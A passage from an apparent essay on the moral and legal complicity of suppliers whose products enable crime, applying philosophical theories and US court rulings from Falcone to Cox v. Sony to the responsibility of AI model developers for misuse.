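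Irreversible help can matter a great deal even if it comes early, because it may determine what follows. Lepora and Goodin's main example is the refugee camps that grew up outside Rwanda after the 1994 genocide. Soldiers and militiamen who had carried out the genocide fled among the refugees, took control of the camps, stole aid and used the civilians as human shields. The people who set up the camps had not separated the fighters from the civilians. Lepora and Goodin count this as definitely essential to the abuse that followed. It was also very hard to undo, because nobody could in practice separate the fighters once they had settled in, or legally revoke their refugee status once they had it.

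Food and water were different, since an agency could presumably stop sending them. Stopping would have been terrible for the refugees, and Lepora and Goodin think medical and logistical help at the height of a cholera epidemic was right even though it strengthened the militias. But an agency that can stop has to keep asking whether it should. If it learns that the militia is selling the donated rice and then sends more, it is responsible for the new shipment.

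Someone who cannot take her help back has more reason to find out more before she gives it. A developer that publishes a model's weights is in this position, while one that offers hosted access mostly is not. Irreversibility makes mistakes worse, but it isn't bad in itself. A bequest to a hospital, for example, is better if relatives who want the money cannot undo it. A supplier who expects few mistakes may reasonably accept irreversibility.

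Lepora and Goodin also ask whether the helper helped make the plan. One scientist may help to plan a nuclear bomb while another makes a part to order, purely for pay. Both are complicit, but the planner contributes in a way that the other doesn't. In a short restatement of their view, they also consider how often someone helps, so helping every week is worse than helping once.

### Why they judge beforehand

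All these measures concern what the helper could have expected when she acted. Lepora and Goodin use this standard because morality is supposed to guide action, and people can only be guided by what they can know at the time. Suppose a second assassin stands ready in case the first one's gun jams, but the first shot kills the victim and the second assassin is not needed. Lepora and Goodin still regard the second assassin's part as potentially essential, because the first gun could have jammed.

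Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, disagrees, at least about the death. He thinks a back-up who never has to act can truthfully say that she did not cause the outcome, so she is not responsible for it, though she may well be responsible for having agreed to be the back-up. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Lepora and Goodin are judging her conduct, while Kiener is asking who is responsible for the death.

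If we judge suppliers by what they could have expected when they acted, good luck does not excuse carelessness. A careful supplier also escapes blame for harm that nobody could have expected, which will matter a good deal for software.

### Taking part without changing anything

The American philosopher Christopher Kutz's best-known case of complicity is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when hundreds of planes started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of people. The city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed home, so every airman could say that he had made no difference. If blame depends on making a difference, it is hard to find anyone in the planes to blame. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, describes a similar difficulty with genocide, which seems to be a wrong beyond the separate murders, so that no individual murderer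 is guilty of it.

According to Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, the airmen are accountable because they intended to take part. They carried out the raid together, and each must answer for it "independently of the actual difference I make", in the words of a principle quoted in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*. That article says an airman might therefore be obliged to feel regret and remember what happened, and perhaps to support peace with Germany after the war. We would not ask this of someone who had stayed at home. We would think there was something wrong with the airman if he said he didn't care because the same number would have died without him.

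Lepora and Goodin also condemn the airmen, but on causal grounds. In an ordinary raid, each crew's bombs usually kill some people whom nobody else's bombs would have killed. At Dresden each crew was at least potentially essential, since its bombs would have mattered in some possible course of events. The crews' actions together also made up the firebombing, which was the wrong itself. So Dresden separates the two theories less sharply than it seems to.

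Two cases show more clearly how Kutz's view differs from Lepora and Goodin's. Suppose a merchant sells fuel to the squadron, knowing it is for the Dresden raid. He only wants to be paid, and wouldn't mind if fog cancelled the raid once he had the money. Lepora and Goodin would call him complicit because he knowingly contributes. Kutz's principle doesn't by itself make him accountable, because he takes part only in the sale. Now suppose a volunteer slips into the last plane, which carries no bombs, so that he can tell himself he was there. Nobody else knows, and nothing he does could affect the raid. Kutz's principle makes him accountable for the bombing. Lepora and Goodin would have to say that he isn't complicit because he contributed nothing, though he may be at fault in some other way.

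Each theory seems to get one of these cases right. The volunteer is surely complicit in what he joined, and the merchant can hardly excuse himself by saying it was only business. Most AI developers resemble the merchant. A company that sells access to strangers almost never intends to join in a fraud, so a theory that required such an intention would clear nearly all developers, regardless of what they knew.

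Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, would resist the verdict on the volunteer. He starts from Solzhenitsyn's remark that the lie may come into the world and even dominate it, "but not through me", and argues that a wrong can't come through someone who made no difference to it. Accomplices make a difference as principals do, but they make it through what the principals do. He thinks that even failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice, but that it usually doesn't, because people are better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's, and policing everyone else would be a poor use of effort. This practical reason weakens when the outsider is well placed to intervene, as the provider in Case C is when its own monitoring system keeps flagging the account.

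A person may also contribute to a wrong without making a difference to the outcome. Katz, who writes about consumers, argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a wrong even when there are so many other buyers that the outcome would be the same without it. If ten people push a car that five could have moved, each of the ten helped to push it. That seems right, and it lets us blame the Dresden crews without relying on intention alone. But Katz admits that the argument doesn't explain why anyone should avoid making such a tiny contribution.

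### "If I don't, someone else will"

In 2014 the police in Hong Kong used British tear gas on peaceful demonstrators. Philip Hammond, then the British foreign secretary, called the origin of the gas "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* quotes this as an example of what he calls the inconsequence argument, a form of the replaceability argument. *When AI Moves Downstream*, by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, discusses interviews in which programmers used the same argument about their work on a free program for making deepfakes (convincing fake videos of real people). They considered their own part insignificant because so many interchangeable alternatives were on the way.

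The argument has some merit. In a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a traveller called Jim meets a soldier who is about to shoot twenty villagers. The soldier offers to spare nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Many people who think it wrong to kill an innocent person to save others still believe that Jim may accept. Christensen points out that most of them would change their minds if the soldier asked Jim to shoot someone in the next village who was in no danger. So it seems to matter that the victim will die anyway.

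A story the philosopher Jonathan Glover invented in 1975 is often used against the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred bandits attack a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit steals one plate of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral qualms, so each takes just one bean from every plate. Because nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, they leave "pleased to have done no harm", in Glover's words, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). But together they have again taken all ten thousand beans, and the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

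In Glover's example, each bandit takes one bean from each of a hundred plates. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to anybody, but together they eat all the food. Glover concluded that it is a mistake to count a harm as zero because it is too small to notice. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his article, he assigned each bandit his fraction of the total harm. Each bandit's hundred beans add up to one lunch, so he is as guilty as he was the week before, when he stole one person's whole lunch.

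The bean story is a reply to someone who says his share is too small to matter, but it does not quite work against someone who says he would be replaced. If one bandit stays home, a bean is left on every plate, whereas if one firm refuses to sell tear gas and another fills the order, the police have as much gas as before. Glover saw this distinction and accepted that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong, even when the act is taking a job in a chemical-weapons laboratory that somebody else would otherwise take.

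But he thought such cases were rarer than people claim. Small acts can start spirals, as when a political party loses a few votes, looks unlikely to win and then loses many more. He also worried that if people generally believed that acts which make no difference are permissible, they would use that belief to justify all sorts of wrongdoing. One solution he discussed was to keep the doctrine quiet.

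A version of the bandits' trick does work with replacement. Suppose only three firms make tear gas, and each would gladly fill the order if the others refused. Each can truthfully say that its refusal would change nothing, but if all three refused, the police would have no gas. If "someone else would have sold it" is a complete excuse, it excuses all three, and nobody is to blame for supplying the gas. Someone who judges acts by their results might reply that the firms are to blame for not agreeing to refuse together. That is a fair reply if they could have agreed, but it doesn't apply to a firm whose rivals will not listen. If that firm refuses, it gives up its profit and the demonstrators are gassed anyway.

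Christensen also questions the facts on which the excuse depends. Buyers normally choose a supplier for a reason, such as better quality or a lower price, and an extra seller may push prices down so that a brutal government can afford more. He therefore thinks sellers should presume that their sales make a difference until they have evidence to the contrary. He imagines an exporter who sells despite strong evidence that nobody else is offering the same weapons on the same terms. Somebody else was in fact offering them, so the sale made no difference, but it was still wrong given the evidence the exporter had. In another of his cases, an official approves a sale without looking at the evidence, which showed that the sale would change nothing. Christensen thinks she acted wrongly too.

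Lepora and Goodin's idea of centrality allows for the same doubts as a matter of degree. The ready supply of other ladders lowered the cousin's contribution from 0.6 to 0.3. It would fall to zero only if the burglar were certain of finding another ladder. Researchers can try to measure how easily a wrongdoer could replace a given AI model.

In some cases, though, abstaining really does change nothing. The philosopher Victor Tadros imagines that the soldier plans to kill only one villager and offers Jim some jellybeans, which would otherwise go to waste, to do it for him. The villager is no worse off if Jim agrees. Tadros thinks it is "surely wrong for Jim to kill", and it is hard to disagree.

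An arms dealer might object that Jim has to kill the villager to get his jellybeans, whereas the dealer has his money once the weapons are delivered. If rebels blew up the weapons the next morning, his plan would still have succeeded. Christensen accepts this distinction but suggests a different complaint, that the dealer treats other people's helplessness as a chance to make money. An undertaker also makes money from misfortune, but by relieving it. Christensen thinks this complaint has potential but prefers another, that a sale can harm the victims through what it expresses, in addition to any physical harm they would have suffered anyway.

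The jellybean case shows at least that "it would have happened anyway" is not always a sufficient excuse, though it doesn't show that the excuse is worthless. Jim's only reason to contribute is the jellybeans. A supplier whose product does a great deal of good has a much stronger reason to keep supplying it, and the case for refusing is weaker if refusing would protect nobody. Slater reasoned similarly about his shop clerk.

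### When many people contribute

Many people handle a general-purpose model before anyone misuses it, and most of them do nothing that looks wrong by itself. The philosopher Luciano Floridi devised his theory of distributed moral responsibility for such cases. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how, under this theory, many local acts that are neither good nor evil can add up to a good or evil result. The theory then assigns full responsibility to everyone who was causally relevant to that result, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to override this assignment.

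Happe and colleagues apply this to people who build AI hacking agents, programs that use a language model to break into computer systems. Companies hire experts to attack their systems and find the weak points, and an agent can do some of this work cheaply, but criminals can use the same agent. Under Floridi's theory, the researchers who wrote the agent would also be fully responsible for a break-in.

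The obvious objection is that this theory blames people who could neither foresee nor prevent the harm. Happe and colleagues test the theory with an example. A careful tool-maker builds an agent with the best safeguards available, so that it attacks only its intended targets. Later, somebody replaces the language model inside it with a more capable one, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. The tool-maker's code has not changed. Happe and colleagues conclude that the tool-maker is still part of what caused the harm and may keep some responsibilities that come with the role, but that the grounds for blame are weak.

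That seems right, although the excuse will not cover later developers. Happe and colleagues also report that one hacking prototype, called cochise, became 16 to 25 times more successful with the models that came out around November 2025. Anyone who publishes a similar tool after that has been warned that a better model may make it far more effective. Much in Floridi's theory depends on how easily the default can be overridden. If a lack of foresight always overrides it, the theory comes close to Lepora and Goodin's, but if it seldom does, the objection succeeds.

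In 2019 Marty Wolf and colleagues adapted Floridi's approach to software that other people build on. Grodzinsky and colleagues explain that the scheme sorts programs into two kinds by their features. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into instructions a machine can run, has a "fixed history", and its author has little responsibility for what people write with it. A program that matches DNA samples has a "chained history", and its developers bear responsibility for later uses because it handles sensitive data for a special purpose. Other factors in the scheme are how risky the software is, how close it is to the hardware, and how much the developer knows about or controls its future users.

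AI has features of both kinds. Grodzinsky and colleagues find that its general purpose suggests a fixed history, as with the compiler, while its risks, its training data and the developer's weak control over who gets it suggest a chained one. On balance they favour the chained history for large language models, mainly because developers choose the training data. Their claim that AI is inherently risky because it changes as it takes in new information is weaker than their other reasons, since the weights of a published language model stay the same until somebody retrains it.

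Grodzinsky and colleagues say that developers of open-source software have more responsibility because they have less control over its users. These developers can't prevent misuse, but they chose to give up that control. Similarly, a man who leaves his car in the street with the keys in it can't stop a drunk from driving it away, but that doesn't make him less responsible.

The scheme is less convincing for harms that a careful developer could not have foreseen when making that choice. For these harms, Grodzinsky and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Trystan Goetze, who compares developers to parents. Parents can be ashamed of what a grown-up child has done, and feel that they should answer for it, without being to blame. Grodzinsky and colleagues allow developers this milder kind of responsibility only if they took proper care to anticipate problems and reduce risks.

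The political philosopher Iris Marion Young proposed a forward-looking kind of responsibility that doesn't assign blame. She was writing about sweatshops, which shoppers, factory owners and governments all help to keep going, though each can plead ignorance, orders or competition. Young proposed that everyone who takes part in such a system shares a responsibility to change it, in addition to any individual liability. This responsibility is greater for people with more power to act. Buddeberg (2026) extends the idea to AI in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. She is mainly concerned with injustices such as the treatment of the badly paid workers who label training data, but she also mentions the lack of adequate safeguards against criminal use of language models.

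A person who could not have foreseen a fraud has no reason to resent being asked to help prevent the next one. Being unable to prevent it alone is not much of an excuse either, because Young expected people to act together. This is probably the best available answer to the tear-gas firm whose rivals will not listen. Refusing to sell would achieve nothing, but the firm could still press for an embargo that also binds its rivals.

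The drawback of Young's model is that it offers little help in judging particular wrongs. Young thought that even the victims of an injustice share the responsibility for ending it, since they know it best and have the strongest motive. That makes sense for factory workers who might form a union, but it would be strange to tell a pensioner who has just lost her savings to a swindler that she shares responsibility for ending fraud. She would still want to know whether the company whose chatbot wrote the swindler's letter had done anything wrong.

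Kiener also discusses responsibility for particular harms, but in a milder sense than blame. He argues that when an AI system does damage, there will usually be too many responsible people, whereas many philosophers worry that there will be none, because nobody controlled or foresaw what the system did. He starts from another of Williams's examples, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling for the driver to shrug and drive on. He owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he took care and could not stop in time. In Kiener's view, anyone who causes or contributes to a harm they had a duty to guard against is answerable for it in this sense, whether or not they were at fault.

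The people who contribute to a self-driving car's crash can include the engineers, the testers, the safety consultants, the regulators and the owner. Kiener explains why it is hard to say how much each of them is responsible if the crash needed all of their contributions. On one theory, causing something means transferring energy to it, so each of them does less than a person who could have caused the crash alone. Another theory defines causing something as making a difference to whether it happens. On that theory, each of them does more than someone whose act was one of several that would each have been enough, because the crash would not have happened if any one of them had not contributed.

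The objection about foresight is fairly weak against answerability, because a developer who took every reasonable precaution can say so and is then not to blame. But Kiener's examples are accidents, and when misuse is deliberate, one may also doubt that a developer contributes to a harm that a swindler freely chose to do. Lepora and Goodin would say that a developer can, and Kiener's duty to guard against the usual risks of an activity could easily cover fraud if fraud is a usual risk of releasing the model.

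Kiener himself is more troubled by the number of people involved. Nobody has time to demand an answer from everyone who worked on a system, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone suitably placed might step forward and take responsibility, which would permit others to hold that person answerable. But he also says that people with a higher degree of responsibility may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. If so, picking out a few is not always arbitrary. The pensioner could reasonably write to the company that ran the chatbot before writing to the engineer who had tested an early version of it.

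## How courts have ruled on tools with both lawful and criminal uses

If a pensioner swindled with the help of a chatbot sues the company behind it, or a prosecutor charges the company, a judge has to decide whether the company's help was unlawful. American judges had long dealt with similar questions before anyone sold access to a language model, in cases about grocers, drug companies, gunmakers and internet firms that served both honest customers and criminals. Their opinions show how much weight they gave to what the supplier knew, what it intended and how many lawful uses its product had.

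The main charge against a helper is aiding and abetting, which means knowingly and culpably helping another person commit a crime or tort (a wrong, such as fraud, for which the victim can sue). Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that prosecutors must normally prove both that the helper took an active step to further the crime and that he wanted it to succeed. For conspiracy, they must prove that he knowingly joined an agreement to commit it. Knowing about the crime is not enough for either charge. This standard is much higher than the one Lepora and Goodin set for complicity, and closer to what theologians call formal cooperation. The merchant who sold fuel for the Dresden raid and cared only about being paid might well not be guilty under it.

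### Sugar and morphine

Joseph Falcone was one of several merchants around Utica, New York, who sold sugar, yeast or cans that ended up at illegal stills. A jury convicted them of conspiring with the distillers, but an appeals court reversed the convictions, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in United States v. Falcone (1940). A conspiracy is an agreement, so nobody can join one without knowing about it. Some of the merchants may have known that a customer was making illicit spirits, but the evidence did not prove they knew he was working with others.

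Learned Hand, the appeals judge in the case, had gone further. He thought a seller in a lawful trade does not become a conspirator just by knowing that a buyer will use the goods to commit a crime. The seller must also promote the buyer's venture in some way and have a stake in its outcome.

Three years later the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company in Buffalo that had sold morphine to a small-town South Carolina doctor who was selling it illegally. The company offered discounts on bulk orders, and the doctor's purchases grew to about 400 ordinary doses a day by the second half of 1939. The federal Bureau of Narcotics had already warned the company that an average doctor needed no more than about 400 doses a year, and that doctors with drug convictions were getting their supplies from it.

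In Direct Sales v. United States (1943), the justices distinguished the case from Falcone's by the goods sold. Anyone may buy sugar, but Congress had restricted morphine because of the harm it can do, so a seller could learn much more about a buyer from a huge order for morphine. The justices still required more than knowledge. They thought the jury could infer that the company meant to join in the doctor's business because it had encouraged his bulk buying and profited from it for years, though a single sale might not have been enough.

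Like sugar, a general-purpose model has many uses. But a provider of hosted access can see what each customer asks for and how often, much as the drug company could from its orders. Falcone's sugar could have been meant for a bakery, whereas a request for ten thousand variations on a bank's security warning, each addressed to a different person, gives the provider more evidence of the customer's purpose.

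### The video recorder and the file-sharing program

Copyright cases bear more directly on general-purpose tools, because a machine that can copy one thing can usually copy another. The Copyright Act has no express rule about when one person is liable for another's infringement, so judges developed a doctrine called contributory infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, traces how the Supreme Court has applied the doctrine.

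In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled on film studios' claim that Sony was liable for copyright infringement by buyers of its Betamax, an early home video recorder. Some buyers did infringe copyright, for example by recording films to sell the copies, but many other people recorded programmes to watch later, which the justices considered lawful. The Court borrowed a rule from patent law that the seller of an ordinary article of commerce is not liable merely because some buyers use it to infringe a patent. It held that Sony was not liable because the Betamax was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The justices also noted that Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale, so it had no later chance to help or hinder them.

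Grokster, the defendant in a 2005 case, gave away software that let people send files directly to one another. People could use it to share files with the owner's permission, but most users exchanged copyrighted music and films. The software seemed to meet the Betamax test, so the lower courts ruled for Grokster. The Supreme Court ruled against it because it had taken "active steps" to encourage infringement. For instance, it had marketed itself to former users of Napster, a similar service notorious for piracy. It had also made no effort to filter out copyrighted files, and its advertising income grew with traffic. The justices added that a failure to filter would not have been enough by itself to make Grokster liable.

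The two rulings are easier to reconcile if we read the Betamax rule as a rule about evidence. When a product has many lawful uses, we can infer almost nothing from its sale about what the seller hoped buyers would do with it. If a jury has seen the seller's plans to attract pirates, it no longer has to infer his intent from the product. On this reading, a model's thousands of lawful uses prevent a court from inferring that the developer intended misuse just because it sold the model, but they would not protect a developer that advertised the model to swindlers.

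### Suppliers who knew

Since then, the Supreme Court has decided several cases in which the supplier knew that criminals were among its customers. One arose from an attack on New Year's night in 2017, when a gunman from the Islamic State killed thirty-nine people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that the companies had known for years that the group recruited and raised money on their platforms. The family argued that the companies had aided and abetted the attack by failing to remove the group and by recommending its posts to people likely to be interested.

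In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this claim. The Court wrote that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" (quoted in Just Security). The companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user, and their recommendation software matched its posts with likely viewers as it did other content. The family also could not show a close connection between the platforms and the attack.

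The justices took much of their test from Halberstam v. Welch, a 1983 case about a burglar's partner. Linda Hamilton lived with Bernard Welch and did the paperwork for his sales of stolen gold, silver and antiques. When Welch killed a doctor during a burglary, an appeals court held Hamilton liable to the doctor's family, although she was not there and had not planned any killing. She had spent years helping one man run a criminal business, which is different from letting anyone open an account. The justices added that somebody who provides an ordinary service in an unusual way, or sells especially dangerous goods to a known terrorist group, might still be liable, citing Direct Sales.

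Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025) arose from a suit in which Mexico alleged that American gunmakers supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for the drug cartels, and designed and marketed some guns to appeal to the cartels. A 2005 federal law protects gunmakers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, unless the maker knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Mexico therefore had to argue that the makers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

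The justices unanimously held that Mexico had not alleged enough to show that the manufacturers were accomplices. The manufacturers sold mostly through distributors, and Mexico had not named particular dealers they knowingly helped. They had declined to restrict dealers more tightly than the law did, but judges rarely treat a failure to prevent crime as assistance. The designs that supposedly appealed to cartels also appealed to many lawful buyers. The manufacturer of even a very dangerous product is therefore not an accomplice if it is merely indifferent to how some buyers use it.

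In both cases the supplier knew generally that some customers were criminals. Cox Communications, an American internet provider, had more specific information. Record companies had hired a firm to look for people sharing music illegally. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) reports that they relied on more than 163,000 notices of infringement in their case against Cox. They argued that Cox kept repeat offenders connected to keep their subscriptions, while it cut off customers who did not pay. A jury awarded them $1 billion.

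The appeals court set aside the part of that verdict that held Cox vicariously liable. Under copyright law, someone is vicariously liable if he can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement, whether or not he knows about it. The court decided that Cox did not profit directly, because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did online. But the court upheld the finding of contributory infringement, reasoning that supplying internet access to someone you know will use it to infringe is "exactly the sort of culpable conduct" that contributory liability covers.

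The Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al* (2026) reversed that judgment and sent the case back to the appeals court. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Thomas wrote for seven of the nine justices that contributory infringement requires intent, which a plaintiff can prove only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as Grokster did, or that the service was tailored to it. Under the opinion's definitions, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a provider induces infringement if it "actively encourages infringement through specific acts", and its service is tailored to infringement if the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Internet access has lawful uses, and Cox had not promoted piracy and had responded to the notices with warnings, suspensions and some terminations.

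Ochoa (2026) points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that for more than fifty years, appeals courts had asked whether a defendant knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. The Supreme Court majority seems to have discarded that test. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because it had not intended to help the infringers, but she thought the majority had narrowed secondary liability for no good reason. Earlier opinions had left open whether ordinary aiding-and-abetting liability could apply to copyright. She also thought internet providers would now have little reason to disconnect anyone.

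The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies when users create infringing material. A general-purpose model cannot count as "tailored" to infringement under the majority's definition, so a copyright owner relying on this doctrine would need evidence of something like Grokster's marketing. The ruling does not govern other kinds of misuse, such as the hacking in Case C, which falls under different statutes. But the provider in that case is in much the same position as Cox, because it received repeated warnings about a particular account and kept serving it.

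### Backpage and FedEx

Just Security compares two prosecutions to show what makes a provider's knowledge evidence of intent. One involved Backpage, a classified advertising website that carried many advertisements for prostitution. In 2018 the Justice Department seized the site and charged seven people involved in it with facilitating prostitution, among other crimes. The Travel Act, under which the facilitation charges were brought, requires much the same intent as aiding and abetting.

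According to the indictment, Backpage's staff removed explicit language from advertisements before publishing them and taught advertisers how to reword notices to get past the site's own moderators. The company also capped the number of reports it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and it pursued the prostitution market after its competitor Craigslist had left. The chief executive and the marketing director pleaded guilty and testified against their colleagues. In 2023, a jury convicted three other officers, though it convicted one of them, the co-founder Michael Lacey, only of money laundering. The jury acquitted two lower-ranking employees, so even very damaging evidence about the company was not enough to convict everyone charged.

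Prosecutors accused FedEx of delivering drugs for online pharmacies that sold them without valid prescriptions. They said that two federal agencies and Congress had warned the company, and that it kept shipping for some pharmacies even after their owners were arrested or convicted. UPS, its main competitor, had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. FedEx went to trial before a judge who reportedly doubted that it had intended anything illegal. He asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who had dealt regularly with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies. The prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

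The guide draws three signs of intent from this contrast: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company had shaped its business around them. Backpage's staff worked on individual advertisements and gave advice on getting prostitution advertisements past moderators, which is useful only to criminals. The company also designed its site to profit from the illegal advertisements. FedEx only moved parcels, offered the pharmacies the same service as any other shipper, and did only a small part of its trade with them.

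By these signs, an AI company would face the most legal risk if it helped users get around its own safeguards, or sold a version of its model for purposes that are almost never legitimate. An ordinary provider would face little risk, even if it knew that some customers were criminals. Detailed help is harder to assess when a model provides it. FedEx's drivers did not write the pharmacies' questionnaires, but a chatbot will write a fraudulent letter line by line and improve it on request, much as Backpage's staff improved the advertisements. Backpage's staff knew what they were editing, but in Case A no employee of the provider reads the letters, and anyone who did would see ordinary bank correspondence.

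The contrast is also weaker evidence than it looks, since no court ruled on FedEx's conduct and the Justice Department did not explain why it dropped the case. Prosecutors may have thought the law was against them, or only that their witnesses would hurt the case. FedEx had ignored warnings about restricted drugs, as Direct Sales had, and UPS evidently took the allegations against it seriously enough that it paid $40 million to settle them.

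A company can sometimes commit a crime without intending to help anyone else commit one, if it consciously disregards a serious danger it has created. The guide's clearest example is the case of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their building. There had been about thirty earlier incidents, and people had repeatedly told her to muzzle the dogs. The California Supreme Court held that awareness of endangering another person's life could be enough for the "implied malice" that murder requires. The guide suggests that a developer might be at similar risk if it received repeated, credible warnings that its model was contributing to a specific, imminent harm and chose not to adopt feasible safeguards that others widely used.

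But prosecutors rarely win such cases against manufacturers. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford over a fatal fire in a Pinto, after prosecutors argued that the company knew the car's fuel tank was dangerous. Convictions may be even harder to win when a criminal chooses to do the harm, because a swindler, unlike Knoller's dogs, is responsible for his own conduct.

In August 2025 the Justice Department said how it would treat software developers. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, told a digital-currency industry conference in Wyoming that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime" (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*). He said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be responsible when someone else misuses those tools, and that prosecutors should charge the person who did. He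 added that contributing code to an open-source project does not make a developer liable unless the developer specifically intends to assist a crime.

Galeotti's statement is a limited guide to AI because it described how one administration meant to use its discretion, mainly over digital currencies, and a speech does not bind judges or later attorneys general. He also said that the department would keep prosecuting people who knowingly aid fraud, and that it would consider everything a developer did, "end-to-end". Just Security nevertheless thinks the similarities between the two technologies make federal charges against AI developers less likely without clear evidence of criminal intent.

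One of Galeotti's more specific promises is relevant to open weights. A federal statute prohibits transmitting money that one knows is linked to crime. He said that the department would not approve new charges under it over software that is truly decentralised and only automates payments between users, if the person charged has no custody or control of the users' money. A developer who gives up control is therefore safer from prosecution under that statute, but Grodzinsky and colleagues thought that giving up control increases a developer's responsibility. The two positions are compatible because Galeotti was considering whether someone had committed a crime by handling the money, while Grodzinsky and colleagues were considering whether it was right to release something that nobody could afterwards control.

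### Why lawful uses should excuse harmful ones

All these rulings give some weight to a product's lawful uses, but it is not obvious why they should. A factory that poisons a river is not excused because it also makes good bicycles. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder call the appeal to generality "superficially intuitive" but puzzling on reflection, because it is unclear why a technology's other uses should override the fact that some of its uses are harmful. According to their abstract, though, six factors explain when the appeal is persuasive, and they use these factors to analyse generative AI. On their view, calling a model general-purpose does not settle whether its provider may disclaim responsibility.

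The Betamax ruling suggests that selling a tool with lawful uses does not by itself prove that the seller intended the unlawful ones. This is probably the soundest reason for shielding sellers from liability, but it is narrow. It helps a defendant when the charge depends on intention, but not when the accusation is carelessness, as it usually is in negligence suits.

Another reason is that honest users would suffer if developers had to pay for every misuse. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, argues that if creators of general-purpose tools were liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create them. He would prefer governments to regulate risky applications, such as those in hospitals and courts, and leave model development alone. The danger to small developers is real, especially to those who publish their work for free, but the argument is less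 persuasive for most leading models, whose developers are big businesses with well-funded legal teams. Regulating applications in places like hospitals also would not stop individuals from using models to commit fraud at home.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as a "platform" technology, one on which practically all other social and economic activity may come to depend. It argues that American law gives providers of such technologies significant or near-total protection from tort suits over misuse, because the technologies have so many conceivable uses and misuses. It considers tort liability a poor way to govern what users do with a platform, a view compatible with supporting tort liability in general. It adds that liability is especially dangerous if Americans want their own companies to keep developing AI.

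This is broadly right as history, and Cox strengthens it. But some of the protection came with conditions, so Congress evidently thought it could shield platforms and still expect something of them in return. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an internet company could avoid liability for its users' infringements if, among other things, it adopted a reasonable policy for disconnecting repeat offenders. Cox had lost that protection because its policy was inadequate, but it won in the Supreme Court because the majority decided it didn't need the protection.

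The essay also considers what would happen if courts made developers pay. Exempting telephone companies from liability for crimes planned by phone might be sensible even if one of them had behaved disgracefully, because holding it liable would lead the others to listen to everyone's calls. We can therefore infer little about a company's behavior from such an exemption.

### Tools that can refuse

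A supplier can also argue that it could not keep the good uses without the bad. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this point about computers in *The Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer*, a short Princeton CITP post prompted by a report that people in Washington had come to see the general-purpose computer as a threat. Felten wrote that a designer can build a machine that does everything other computers can do, or one that does only a tiny fraction of the interesting things, but nothing in between. He admitted that he did not know how to explain this simply to people outside his field. The rough idea is that a few basic operations, such as storing a number, comparing two numbers and repeating a step, are enough to carry out any computation. Removing those operations to stop a machine from copying films would also stop it from doing accounts.

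Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, apply this lesson to generative AI. They warn policymakers against hoping for a model that can do "everything but X". They observe that a toaster cannot design a bioweapon, but it can't do much besides make toast. Their subject is machine unlearning, which covers methods for making a trained model lose particular knowledge or stop producing certain outputs. Deleting a document from the training data and retraining the model may not remove the ability, since a model can often infer from other material what the document would have taught it.

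One example is CommonCanvas, an image model whose developers trained it only on pictures with permissive licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copies of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's holiday photographs from places like Disney World, and the model can still draw something very like him. Dangerous knowledge is similarly difficult to exclude. A developer could leave out the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but could hardly leave out everything from which a person might derive a poison, because that would mean leaving out school chemistry. Even then, users could type the missing facts into their requests and ask the model to reason from them.

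Felten's point, however, is about what a machine can do. A company that runs a model on its own computers also decides which requests the model will answer. No engineer could build a good printing press that prints wedding invitations but can't print forged banknotes, but a printer can still decline the job. The provider of a hosted model can also decline requests, and can partly automate that judgement by training the model to refuse and by filtering its inputs and outputs. Sony had no such control over what people recorded with a Betamax after they bought it.

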